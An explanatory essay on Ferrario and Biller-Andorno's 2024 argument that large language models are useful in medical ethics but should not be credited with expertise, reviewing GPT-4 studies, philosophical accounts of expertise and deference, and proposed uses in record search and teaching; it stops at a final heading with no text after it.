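# Ferrario and Biller-Andorno on large language models in medical ethics

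## What does the article claim, and what prompted it?

Medical ethics deals with moral problems in treating patients and in medical research, such as when doctors may override a refusal of treatment, or who decides for a patient in a coma. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether large language models (LLMs), such as GPT-4, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, can help with such problems. LLMs are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and produce answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In *Large language models in medical ethics*, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024) argue that LLMs are useful in medical ethics but that no one should credit them with expertise in it. In the abstract they base this view on an examination of what expertise is and of the "epistemic limitations" of LLMs, meaning limits on what such a program can know or understand. They propose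 two more modest uses: searching health records and the scientific literature for evidence that bears on a case, and helping students and residents practise ethical reflection.

Andrea Ferrario and Nikola Biller-Andorno work at the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, and Ferrario also has a post at the Mobiliar Lab for Analytics at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The article's reference list on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, includes two earlier pieces they wrote with Sophie Gloeckler: a short 2022 commentary on AI in clinical ethics and a 2023 piece on algorithms that predict which goals of care an incapacitated patient would have preferred.

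The *Journal of Medical Ethics* (2024) lists the article under "Responses", and the abstract names the paper it responds to, a test of GPT-4 by Michael Balas and colleagues. The two-page article went online on 22 January 2024 and appeared in print that September (volume 50, issue 9, pages 653–654). On 2 February 2024, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024) followed it with *Curb your enthusiasm*, a post on the journal's blog that recasts the argument as a conversation in a bar between a technology enthusiast and a medical ethicist. The ethicist says that LLMs are not experts in medical ethics, even if they can sometimes imitate one convincingly. This helps clarify the abstract's easily misread request to "refrain from attributing their expertise to medical ethics", which, taken literally, concedes that LLMs have expertise and disputes only where it applies.

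### Ethics consultation and the four principles

The expertise at issue is mainly that of ethics consultants, who advise clinicians, patients or families facing an ethically difficult decision. The *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), a professional body in this field, defines the work as a set of services for people who want to resolve "uncertainty or conflict regarding value-laden concerns" in health care. In the American Medical Association (AMA) code, *10.7.1 Ethics Consultations* (2022) states that the goal is to support informed and deliberate decisions by patients, families, physicians and the care team. Consultants do this by clarifying the issues and values, running the discussion and supplying expertise.

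Some requests for ethics consultation take a single conversation. In a full consultation, one or more consultants chair a structured meeting that can include the treatment team, the patient, relatives and legal representatives. According to *Experiences with remote ethics consultation*, a 2026 interview study with consultants in Germany, most requests come from health professionals, but patients and relatives can make them too. The usual steps are to gather the facts, hear every party, identify the options and reason together towards a recommendation. Much of this work is done in person, and most of it is over by the time an LLM receives a written summary of the case.

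To reason about a case, many consultants use principlism, which applies four principles: respect for autonomy (a patient's right to make decisions about their own care), beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice (treating people fairly, including in how a hospital shares out its resources). Suppose a woman with a spreading infection in her foot refuses the amputation that her surgeons think will save her life. Respect for autonomy favours accepting her refusal, and beneficence favours the operation. Non-maleficence supports either choice, since losing a foot and dying of the infection are both harms.

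The four principles have no fixed ranking, so someone has to weigh them in the case at hand. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) observe in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that, in practice, autonomy often takes precedence when the principles conflict. But her refusal takes precedence only if she has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand what will happen without the operation, weigh it against what she cares about, and state a choice. She may be able to do all of that even while terrified and in tears. A competent consultant would want her capacity checked early, and GPT-4 made a mistake on this point.

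### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM generates its answer about the woman's case piece by piece rather than looking up a ruling. It splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score *z* for every token that could come next. It converts each score into a probability by dividing exp(*z*/*T*) by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. It then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model first on a vast body of writing and then on examples and ratings of good answers, so that the likely continuation of a question is usually a helpful reply.

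The program draws each token at random, and the "temperature", *T*, sets how strongly the draw favours tokens with high scores. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the program picks something other than the top-scoring token about one time in three. At a temperature of 0.5, the top token's probability rises to about 87%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. A different token early in an answer can change the rest of it, so two clinicians who type in the same case may get different advice.

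This problem has been observed in GPT-4. *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management* describes a test in which the model assessed each stroke case five times, each time rating from 1 to 7 how strongly it recommended treatment. Agreement across runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give. It was lower for cases that the researchers had marked in advance as complex.

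In Ferrario and Biller-Andorno's blog dialogue, the ethicist points to this randomness and adds that "we lack the means to fully control" it. That is still strictly true, though the remaining variation can be small. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0 and gave five models 60 short ethics cases, three times each. Two of the models never changed a yes-or-no answer. The least stable, DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer in 9 of the 60 cases. The ethicist's other observation, that LLMs work with the probabilities of words and not with their meanings, is a stronger argument against calling them experts.

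### The GPT-4 study

The study that set all this off came from eleven authors at Canadian hospitals, health services and universities. Balas and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, wanted to know how well GPT-4 could assist medical ethicists. They gave it eight vignettes, short written cases that each pose an ethical problem, and asked a panel of six ethicists to rate its responses out of 5 on six measures. The panel also commented on the responses in words. (The paper's print date is February 2024, but it was out by November 2023, which is how a reply could appear in January.)

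| Measure | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Technical clarity | 4.7 |
| Non-technical clarity | 4.4 |
| Depth | 3.8 |
| Acceptability | 3.8 |
| Overall, all six measures | 4.1 |

The remaining two measures were relevance and reasoning. If the overall score of 4.1 is a plain average of the six measures, those two averaged a little under 4, and the overall score without the two clarity measures would be about 3.9. So the 4.1 partly reflects good writing, the part of the job where one would expect an LLM to do best.

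The scores are imprecise. The panel's agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.71, which Balas and colleagues describe as poor to moderate. With six raters and eight cases, a difference of two or three tenths of a point means very little. The gap of nearly a full point between technical clarity and depth is harder to attribute to noise, and the panel's comments support it. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the subject itself, since ethicists also disagree about one another's answers. The abstract includes no scores for human ethicists on the same vignettes, so we can't tell whether a 3.8 for depth is worse than a working consultant would get.

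The comments are more informative than the scores. GPT-4 could identify the main ethical issues in a case and state them well. Balas (2023), in *From bytes to bedside*, a post on the journal's blog, adds that GPT-4 gave useful procedural guidance and might help ethicists to structure a discussion or pick out the factors that matter. But the panel found that it missed nuances and misapplied some moral principles, and the authors thought it weakest on dilemmas that depend on relationships between people or on values specific to the setting. Balas calls its approach "systematic and mechanistic".

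The one concrete error Balas describes in the post is that GPT-4 sometimes equated a person's emotional state with their decision-making capacity. In the case of the woman with the infected foot, that mistake could decide the outcome. If her distress is taken as proof that she lacks capacity, the decision passes to a relative or a doctor, who may well consent to the amputation she refused. An answer containing this error could still name all four principles correctly and read well. A busy clinician might not catch the mistake, which is a reason to be wary of the high marks for clarity.

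### A multiple-choice test of ChatGPT

Jamie Chen, Angelo Cadiente and colleagues reported a cruder test of an older model in the same issue, directly after Balas and colleagues' paper. The reference list on PhilArchive includes both papers. Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 (April 2023 version) 114 multiple-choice bioethics questions from UWorld and AMBOSS, two commercial question banks. The questions were at the level of third- and fourth-year medical students in the United States, and ChatGPT answered 68 of them (59.6%) correctly.

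The model did better on questions about death and the patient-physician relationship, and poorly on informed consent. It tended to make mistakes by getting the facts or rules wrong, or by failing to apply them properly to the case. Chen and colleagues caution that some topics and specialties had few questions, so the results by subject are less reliable than the overall score. The poor result on informed consent is still suggestive, because the two studies found problems in related areas using different models and methods. Informed consent puts respect for autonomy into practice, and capacity is one of its conditions. However, multiple-choice questions have set answers, which most cases that reach an ethics consultant lack.

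Both papers describe models from 2023, so neither is a guide to what LLMs can do now. By May 2025, a medical ethics teacher had reported in BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed most fourth-year medical students on a test of judgement in the subject.

### The view that the article resists

Balas and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 needed further refinement before it could be used effectively in clinical settings, and that evaluation should continue. They did not claim that it was an expert. In the blog post, Balas describes it as an auxiliary tool for medical ethicists, calls human oversight crucial, and acknowledges that the study covered few dilemmas and used few raters. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno disagree with little of this. In their abstract, they fairly report GPT-4's skill at articulating issues and its lack of depth, and they welcome more research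 on LLMs in ethical decision-making.

Ferrario and Biller-Andorno argue against taking such results further, as the technology enthusiast in their dialogue does. The enthusiast argues that GPT-4's answers are precise and fit the context, which would be impossible if the model didn't understand what the user needs. The enthusiast also claims that Balas and colleagues have shown that GPT-4 reaches a good understanding across a range of ethical problems. On this view, understanding is the core ability of a human expert, and LLMs have it, so we should treat them as experts.

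The enthusiast in the dialogue overstates the study. Six ethicists judged the written responses, and what they reported about depth and nuance counts against a claim of good understanding. The enthusiast is also a fictional character, and the dialogue names no researcher who defends the whole argument. But a tired clinician using a chatbot could easily go from "its answers are good" to "it understands" to "trust it as you would an expert", and this could affect a patient even if no one defends the argument in print.

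The ethicist in the dialogue objects to the second step, replying that an answer can be relevant even if the model has not understood the question. The article does disagree with Balas and colleagues here, though it does not stress the point. They treat GPT-4's shortcomings as something to refine, which leaves open the possibility that a later model might overcome them. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno argue from the nature of expertise and the limits of the technology, so a score of 5 out of 5 on all eight vignettes would not by itself change their answer.

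## Why do the authors deny that an LLM can be an expert in medical ethics?

The ethicist in Ferrario and Biller-Andorno's blog dialogue makes the argument in a few lines. In steps, it goes like this:

1. An expert understands the field.
2. An expert also has intellectual virtues, the traits of a good inquirer, such as conscientiousness, curiosity, perseverance and humility.
3. An LLM computes the probabilities of words, partly at random, and this is not understanding.
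4. We cannot ascribe the intellectual virtues to an LLM.
5. So an LLM is not an expert in medical ethics, even when its answers are relevant to the case.

Either gap would be enough to rule out expertise, so a critic has to answer both. These steps come from the dialogue, and the abstract does not spell them out. In the dialogue, the ethicist grants that LLMs retrieve information about medical ethics "pretty well", but argues that they fall short on "the depths of human experiences", which an expert has to understand, relate to the norms of medical practice and turn into a plan for treatment.

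The enthusiast then compares an LLM to an excellent actor who performs a very complex script with some improvisation but no grasp of its content. The ethicist likes the comparison and thinks LLMs, like actors, can be useful by moving an audience and prompting it to reflect. But "we do not really know how much truth lies in the script", and it is up to us to find out.

### What Goldman, Croce and Elgin contribute

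The article cites work by three philosophers that helps explain why anyone would accept the first two steps. In *Expertise* (2018), as quoted in Michel Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Alvin Goldman proposes that an expert has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks they could not manage alone, by passing on distinctive knowledge or skill. Goldman then suggests that this capacity comes from having more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the field than most people have.

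Croce argues against that suggestion with the case of Denny, a ski instructor with an exceptional memory. Denny's brother has to take a physiology exam, which draws 100 multiple-choice questions from a published list of 10,000. Denny memorises the whole list with the correct answers and feeds them to his brother, who passes with distinction. Denny now has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people, and he has helped his brother, but he is not an expert because he doesn't understand how the facts he memorised fit together. Croce therefore defines an expert as someone who understands the field better than most people do, rather than someone who has more true beliefs about it.

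Croce uses Catherine Elgin's *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), which the article also cites, to explain what "better" means. Understanding comes in degrees along three dimensions. Breadth is the ability to fit a belief into a wider set. For example, the belief that a terrified patient can still have decision-making capacity fits into a set of beliefs about consent and refusal. Depth is the number of beliefs in the set and of the non-trivial inferences that connect them. Significance is seeing why the belief matters. In the case of the woman refusing amputation, it matters because it may settle who decides. GPT-4 missed a connection of this kind when it equated distress with incapacity.

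Croce also separates experts from epistemic authorities, sources whose judgement gives someone else good reason to believe what they say. Croce reserves "expert" for people who can advance their discipline. A grandmother with a vague idea of zoology can be an authority for a grandson who wants to know how fish breathe, though she knows no more than most adults. On Croce's account, which the article cites in an earlier version from 2018, an authority must be more reliable than the person asking and must answer in a way that is sensitive to that person's needs. An ethics consultant at a bedside acts mostly as an authority in this sense, so even if an LLM is not an expert, a clinician still needs to know how far to trust it.

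### *Experts or Authorities?* and the hybrid agent

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) discuss expertise and authority at length for AI systems in general. They reject the view that a highly accurate system should count as an expert and an authority, which would oblige people to rely on its predictions. Their argument draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have and intellectual abilities that these systems do not show, and that accuracy alone can't make up for either. A working-paper version is dated 4 September 2023, more than four months before the medical ethics article went online, so Ferrario was probably drawing on the same ideas in both.

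The longer paper leaves more room for AI authority. According to the *New Publication* notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the paper's conclusion about expertise applies to LLMs, but AI can hold "weak authority in certain contexts".

Ferrario and colleagues also argue that a person who successfully "appropriates" an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can become both an expert and an authority. This claim appears in neither the abstract of the medical ethics article nor the dialogue. They rely on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can be spread across people and their tools, and on Croce's account of how groups can have intellectual virtues. On this view, trust and any obligation to believe should attach to the hybrid and not to the software.

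Suppose a consultant asks an LLM for objections to her draft recommendation about the amputation. It raises a good one about the patient's reasons for refusing, but also treats the patient's tears as evidence of incapacity. The consultant keeps the first point and rejects the second. Her advice is better for having used the LLM, and it would make sense to trust the two together. A doctor who just pastes the LLM's answer into the notes has presumably not appropriated it.

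A human-LLM hybrid is easy to accept as an expert when the human is already one. It is less easy when the human is a novice, because much of the pair's expertise would then seem to come from the LLM, which is hard to reconcile with the flat denial that the LLM has any. Ferrario and colleagues could fairly answer that a whole often has abilities that none of its parts has, but this leaves open how much the human has to know beforehand.

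### Could the ability to help be enough?

The objections to this position come from wider debates about AI, understanding and moral expertise, and do not address the article by name. One objection starts from Goldman's opening proposal. A junior doctor who asks an LLM about the refused amputation may learn that someone has to assess the patient's capacity, and how to do it, which the doctor would not have worked out alone. Helping the doctor in this way looks like the ability Goldman describes.

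The philosopher David Coady proposes an even lower standard, requiring only that experts be much better informed than most people in their own community. Croce gives the example of Emma, who has read an introductory medical textbook and lives among the followers of a faith healer. On Coady's view, Emma is an expert in medicine in that community. By the same reasoning, an LLM would be an expert in ethics on any hospital ward where nobody has studied the subject.

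Croce replies that a definition this broad would also make Denny and the grandmother experts. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno could answer more simply that they already grant that LLMs can help people, and they call this being useful. Calling it expertise instead changes the word without showing that the program understands anything. This reply works only if understanding makes a difference to the person getting the help. Understanding doesn't make a correct answer any more correct, but it matters when the doctor has to judge whether the program will be right in the next case.

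### Does word prediction rule out understanding?

The argument is weakest where it infers that an LLM lacks understanding because it computes word probabilities. An accurate description of a person's brain as cells passing electrical signals to one another leaves open whether the person understands ethics. To predict the next token accurately in a text about a refusal, an LLM may have to keep track of who is refusing what and why, since these details affect how the text continues. Whether a model does this depends on its inner workings, and the form of its output doesn't settle the question.

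The appeal to randomness is weaker still. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but nobody would think that this made the program understand. Variation between runs is a reason to doubt a model's reliability, which is a separate question from whether it understands. The comparison with an actor is also flawed, because an actor playing a surgeon needs someone else to write the lines. If she improvised good answers to real surgeons' questions all evening, the audience would start to wonder whether she had medical training.

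A better defence draws on *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that generative systems, even when they are accurate, have "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". A consultant who says that distress removes capacity can hear a counterexample, take the claim back and judge the next patient differently. An LLM can also write a retraction, but unless someone retrains it or stores the correction, it may make the same mistake with the next user.

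This defence is now harder to state in such absolute terms, because many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and in it they sometimes check a step and drop it. This text might be evidence of understanding, but it isn't proof, and it also makes readers worse at judging whether the model understands. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that visible reasoning encourages people to attribute human qualities and superior knowledge to a model, and to defer to it.

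Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject a similar mental requirement for scientific discovery, arguing that credit for a discovery should not depend on capacities such as awareness or general understanding. One could say the same of expertise, but the parallel is imperfect. A discovery has already been made, while people consult an expert about a case that no one has settled yet, so it matters why the expert's earlier answers were right. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, agrees with Ferrario and Biller-Andorno about one kind of understanding, arguing that AI can promote pragmatic understanding in people but cannot have it.

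The argument depends largely on whether understanding shows in what someone can do. Croce's three dimensions suggest that it does. Denny, for example, couldn't answer question 10,001, and an examiner could quickly discover that he lacked understanding. But then the claim that LLMs lack understanding is empirical, and GPT-4's mistakes support it only for GPT-4 and similar models. If Ferrario and Biller-Andorno mean something that no performance could reveal, they need a further argument, which the dialogue doesn't contain.

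Their claim about the virtues is more convincing. *Virtues for AI* argues for designing AI with epistemic virtues and notes that work on artificial virtue has dealt almost entirely with moral ones. Engineers could train a model to be humble if humility meant only stating one's confidence accurately, so that answers given with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time. But the ethicist in the dialogue speaks of "striving for excellence in managing knowledge", which also implies caring whether one gets things right, and it is unclear what in an LLM would correspond to that.

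It is less clear that every expert needs such virtues. An arrogant, incurious ethicist who sees what matters in each case still seems to be an expert, though one with a bad character. The best reply is that this ethicist won't remain an expert for long, since law and medicine change and arrogant people are hard to correct. But the virtues are then a means of keeping knowledge current and correct, and a model's developers could do some of that for it.

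### Are human ethicists moral experts?

The argument contrasts LLMs with human experts in ethics, but some philosophers doubt that such experts exist. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce review the reasons for doubt in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*. There may be no moral facts to know, or nobody may be better placed than anyone else to know them, or laypeople may be unable to tell who the experts are. The usual signs of expertise, such as a track record, work only where people agree on what counts as success. If the surgeons override the woman's refusal and she survives, the hospital will have no way to test whether that was right.

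Most philosophers are less sceptical about moral expertise. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost 100 countries, in which a large majority believed that it exists, though they disagreed about what it is. Almost half thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular situations, and almost 40% credited them with only the skills, though the respondents were hardly neutral about their own profession.

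Bina and colleagues distinguish people who judge moral questions well from people who live well, and argue that both can be moral experts. An LLM is a poor candidate for living well. Judging well is another matter, particularly on accounts that look at how someone reasons instead of whether the conclusion is true. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, for instance, list six capacities of a reliable moral judge:

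- logical competence;
- understanding of moral concepts;
- knowledge of the relevant facts;
- openness to revising one's opinions;
- empathic understanding of other people's situations;
- avoidance of bias.

An LLM might do well on the first three. The ethicist's remark about the depths of human experience applies most strongly to empathic understanding, which is a more specific reason for doubt than any argument about word probabilities.

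If the sceptics are right, neither LLMs nor ethicists are experts in medical ethics, and the article's conclusion gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno can reply that a consultant's expertise needn't include knowledge of the one true moral theory. Bina and colleagues point out that accounts of expertise based on good reasoning have trouble appealing to understanding, because philosophers usually take understanding to require truth. Elgin helps Ferrario and Biller-Andorno by arguing that this requirement is too strict, since scientists understand the world through idealised models that are, strictly speaking, false. If she is right, an ethicist can understand the amputation case through four principles that simplify it, even if no one has proved the principles true.

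### Could an LLM deserve deference without being an expert?

A clinician may care less about whether an LLM is an expert than about whether to follow its advice. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) maintain that people compare AI with human experts to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They are answering Eloïse Boisseau, who rejects the comparison and complains in a talk abstract, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, that people "unscrupulously" present such systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses. Majszak and Sartori add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right about the comparison, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno could show that an LLM is not an expert without settling whether a clinician should follow its advice.

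Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tries to answer that question. Lange thinks that a system can be an authority because of its reliability and superior position, even if it has no beliefs. One view of authorities is that their verdict should replace one's own reasons, because anyone who mixes in their own weaker judgement will be right less often. Lange rejects this for AI. Users may assume that the system has already considered everything they know, and it shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. Its output should therefore count as one reason among others. By default the user still defers to a system of proven reliability, but withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions, which are easy to apply to the refused amputation:

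| Lange's condition | How it could arise in the amputation case |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Nobody has validated the model for disputes about capacity |
| The system shows bias or recurring errors | It has confused distress with incapacity before |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | The hospital's ethicist thinks the refusal is valid |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | A nurse knows that the patient has held this view for years |

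Any one of these would be enough. Lange also concludes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities in the first place, and that narrow tools for reading medical images come closest. Qualifying is particularly hard in ethics. A biopsy can show whether a program read a scan correctly, and many such checks can establish the program's reliability. Ethics has no agreed measure of success, so it is hard to see how an LLM could earn the record that Lange's default requires. This supports the caution that Ferrario and Biller-Andorno recommend, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what LLMs understand.

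Sparrow et al. (2025) give a further reason for caution in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that no one can hold a machine to account for the worth of its assertions, so these can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. In the amputation case, that person would be the consultant who checks the model's answer and signs the recommendation.

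## What do the authors think LLMs are useful for?

Ferrario and Biller-Andorno recommend LLMs for finding evidence and for teaching. In both uses a person judges the program's output, so the program doesn't need to be an expert. The abstract mentions each use only briefly, and the blog dialogue adds a little about teaching. The safety of both uses depends largely on what people have to check and whether they can realistically check it.

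### Searching a patient's record

Doctors often want to know what an unconscious patient said about treatment while still well. The answer may be in the patient's record but hard to find. Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, explain that most record systems have no agreed place for it. It may be in a long free-text note or in a scanned form that a text search can't read.

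Suppose a 79-year-old man arrives at hospital unconscious with severe pneumonia, and the team has to decide whether to attempt resuscitation if his heart stops. A doctor asks an LLM to list everything in the patient's record about resuscitation, life support and who should decide for him, with the date of each note and a link to it. A nurse then checks the list against the record.

| What the LLM reports | What the nurse finds |
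|---|---|
| In 2019 he told his family doctor that he never wanted to live on machines | Correct, but he was talking about his brother's years on a ventilator and did not mention resuscitation |
| In 2023 he agreed to a do-not-resuscitate order | Invented: a doctor raised the idea, and he asked for time to think |
| In March 2026 he said he would want resuscitation if he had a fair chance of going home | Correct, and his most recent statement |
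| He has not named anyone to decide for him | Wrong: a scanned form from 2024 names his niece |

The invented order could have stopped staff from trying to save his life. The nurse caught it by opening the note, which took a minute. Omissions are harder to catch, because the links only lead to what the LLM found. She found the scanned form because she looked through the record herself, which a hurried team might not have done.

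Some of the evidence may be missing from the record. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* (2025) found that most emergency patients at higher risk of dying had no living will, advance directive or healthcare proxy on file. Families may have paper copies at home, so someone still has to ask them.

Once the list is corrected, the team still has to make the decision. The doctors must estimate his chance of surviving resuscitation and going home. If they put it at one in ten, someone has to judge whether he would have called that fair. The niece may be sure he would, while the doctors think the attempt would only prolong his dying. The team also has to decide whether his remark from 2019 should still affect the decision. An LLM could set out these disagreements clearly, but the notes don't contain enough information to resolve them.

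Ekbote and colleagues tested this kind of search on 100 real notes about patients' goals of care. Nurses first recorded what each note contained about the patient's priorities, resuscitation status, decision-maker and completed forms. The researchers then gave the notes to an LLM, Mistral 24.07, and told it to answer "Not stated" where information was missing. To compare its answers with the nurses', they converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

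The average similarity was 0.81 for resuscitation status, 0.78 for forms, 0.77 for priorities and 0.61 for the decision-maker. A measure like this can score "wants resuscitation" and "does not want resuscitation" as similar because they share most of their words, so these figures don't show how many answers were correct. As a more direct check, a hospital doctor rated the LLM's and the nurses' answers for 20 notes, without knowing which came from the LLM. On a scale of 1 to 5, the LLM averaged 3 and the nurses 4.

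Mistral 24.07 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But the study used only one note per patient, so it could not test whether an LLM can identify the latest of several statements. Ekbote and colleagues call this ability critical for wider use. They also suggest linking each item in the summary to its source, which would make the nurse's job easier.

### Searching the literature

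For the man with pneumonia, an LLM could also look for survival rates after resuscitation, professional guidance, and published discussions of similar cases. The main risk is that it could give a plausible but incorrect reference. In *Ethics Education for Healthcare Professionals in the Era of chatGPT*, Rahimzadeh, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues (2023) warn that ChatGPT can fabricate information and that most academic work in bioethics is behind paywalls.

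In their own test, four bioethicists at a Texas medical school asked ChatGPT about Texas law on a pregnant woman who refuses a caesarean. ChatGPT cited section 166.046 of the Texas Health and Safety Code for her right to refuse treatment, and they accepted the reference as correct. The section instead sets out what happens when a doctor declines to follow a patient's directive or treatment decision. If bioethicists can miss this error, a clinician on a night shift could too.

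### From finding wishes to predicting them

Before ChatGPT existed, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues interviewed health professionals at a university hospital about how they make resuscitation decisions (*AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, 2022). The interviews suggested that these decisions suffered from poor knowledge of what patients wanted, time pressure and personal bias. Many clinicians were open to support from AI.

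The next step was to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. In a 2022 blog post, *It takes a village to build a good algorithm*, Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler propose predicting individual intensive care patients' goals of care in real time. The "village" includes clinicians, computer scientists, ethicists, designers, patients, and people who have had to decide for a relative.

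Unlike search, prediction estimates an answer that the patient may never have given. The original proposal, the patient preference predictor, would infer this answer from the preferences of people with similar characteristics, such as age. Critics object that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore propose a personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), which Ferrario and Biller-Andorno cite. This version would be an LLM with extra training on the patient's digital footprint, such as social media posts (*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, 2026).

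A prediction is much harder to check than a search result. The nurse can open the note from March 2026 and read what the man said. If a program predicts from his old posts that he would refuse a ventilator, there may be nothing to compare the prediction with. Researchers could measure the program's accuracy on patients who can still answer, but this would give only a general success rate, and the team would still have to decide how far to trust the prediction for him.

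Hospitals have not taken up these predictors. *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* (Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno, 2023) blamed the lack of a structured approach to the epistemological, ethical and practical challenges. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, including Biller-Andorno, 2025) argues instead that the cause is poor design, because developers have treated a predictor as a substitute for an advance directive. Such a predictor gives a few general preferences for every setting, but families and doctors need help with a particular decision at a particular time. This explanation is plausible but hard to test while no hospital uses either kind of predictor.

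### Teaching with an LLM's answers

In Ferrario and Biller-Andorno's dialogue, the technology enthusiast suggests how to use LLMs in teaching. Students could compare an LLM's answers with those of medical ethicists, or discuss fictional cases that the LLM writes. The ethicist agrees that there is "much to do".

Rahimzadeh and colleagues had already tried something similar. They teach at Baylor College of Medicine, where students learn to analyse cases with a five-step "Ethics Work Up". In March 2023 they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to do an ethics work-up on a woman refusing a caesarean she needed. They gave it no details of the case and did not explain the method. ChatGPT wrote a case much like the one they use in class and analysed it by the four principles. It used other approaches, such as feminist ethics, only when they asked.

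Rahimzadeh and colleagues think this default to principlism matters because it suggests that the four principles rank above other approaches, some of which draw on the experience of marginalised groups. It may also leave students with only one way to analyse a case. A better prompt avoids the problem, but a beginner may not know that other approaches exist.

They judged the answers a reasonable model of how a student should present a case. Some of the mistakes might be even more useful in class. ChatGPT warned that it could be unethical to "proceed with a vaginal delivery against the woman's wishes", although she wanted a vaginal delivery. It also concluded that she had the right to refuse the operation, but when they later asked how to tell her that the doctors would operate anyway, it advised explaining that the baby's safety "must take priority". A student who compared these answers with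 an ethicist's could see how easily an LLM accepts the assumptions in a question.

### Could an LLM help to teach virtue?

Rahimzadeh and colleagues doubt that ChatGPT can teach compassion or the motivation to do the right thing. Okamoto, Kataoka and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based medical ethics education*, are more hopeful. They start from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that people learn virtue by imitating exemplars, people who are outstandingly virtuous. They think developers could adapt an LLM to follow rules such as "act compassionately", so that its answers show students how a virtuous doctor would behave. In one of their examples, ChatGPT advises a doctor who has to tell a man he has stage 4 stomach cancer. It suggests telling him that it's natural to feel overwhelmed, and giving him time to take in the news.

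They argue that the LLM does not need to feel compassion for this to work, since teachers already use characters from novels and films as exemplars. If so, Ferrario and Biller-Andorno could deny that LLMs have virtues and still accept them as teaching aids. But the comparison is limited, because a good novel shows what a character gives up to be kind, whereas an LLM gives up nothing when it writes a kind sentence. Students may learn what compassionate doctors say without learning to stay with a patient when tired and behind schedule.

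Okamoto and colleagues also want students to treat an LLM as an adviser rather than a witness, a distinction they take from the philosopher Alison Hills. Accepting testimony means believing a moral claim because someone else has made it, while taking advice means thinking the claim through and reaching one's own view. A student who writes that the woman with the infected foot may refuse amputation "because the LLM says so" has accepted testimony. A student who asks why the patient's decision-making capacity matters, and whether the LLM has mistaken her fear for incapacity, has used the answer as advice and could defend the conclusion to a surgeon.

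Okamoto and colleagues say that current, unmodified LLMs are not good enough for this role. They call even an adapted LLM a "second-best" option for medical schools with too few ethics teachers, and they want teachers to guide students in questioning its answers. They do not extend their proposal to clinical practice.

Ferrario and Biller-Andorno take some encouragement from an experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a human. But this result should also worry anyone who wants students to treat an LLM as an adviser, because people followed advice that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl call "inconsistent" in their title.

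It is unclear whether students learn more ethics with an LLM than without one. Rahimzadeh and colleagues called for studies comparing learning outcomes from LLMs alone and from LLMs combined with existing methods. They added that the evidence is mixed even on whether ordinary ethics teaching achieves its aims. Two years later, Okamoto and colleagues still described the effect on virtue as an empirical question. Neither group measured learning, so the case for teaching ethics with LLMs rests on plausible arguments and a few sample answers.

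### Why not give an LLM the ethicist's job?

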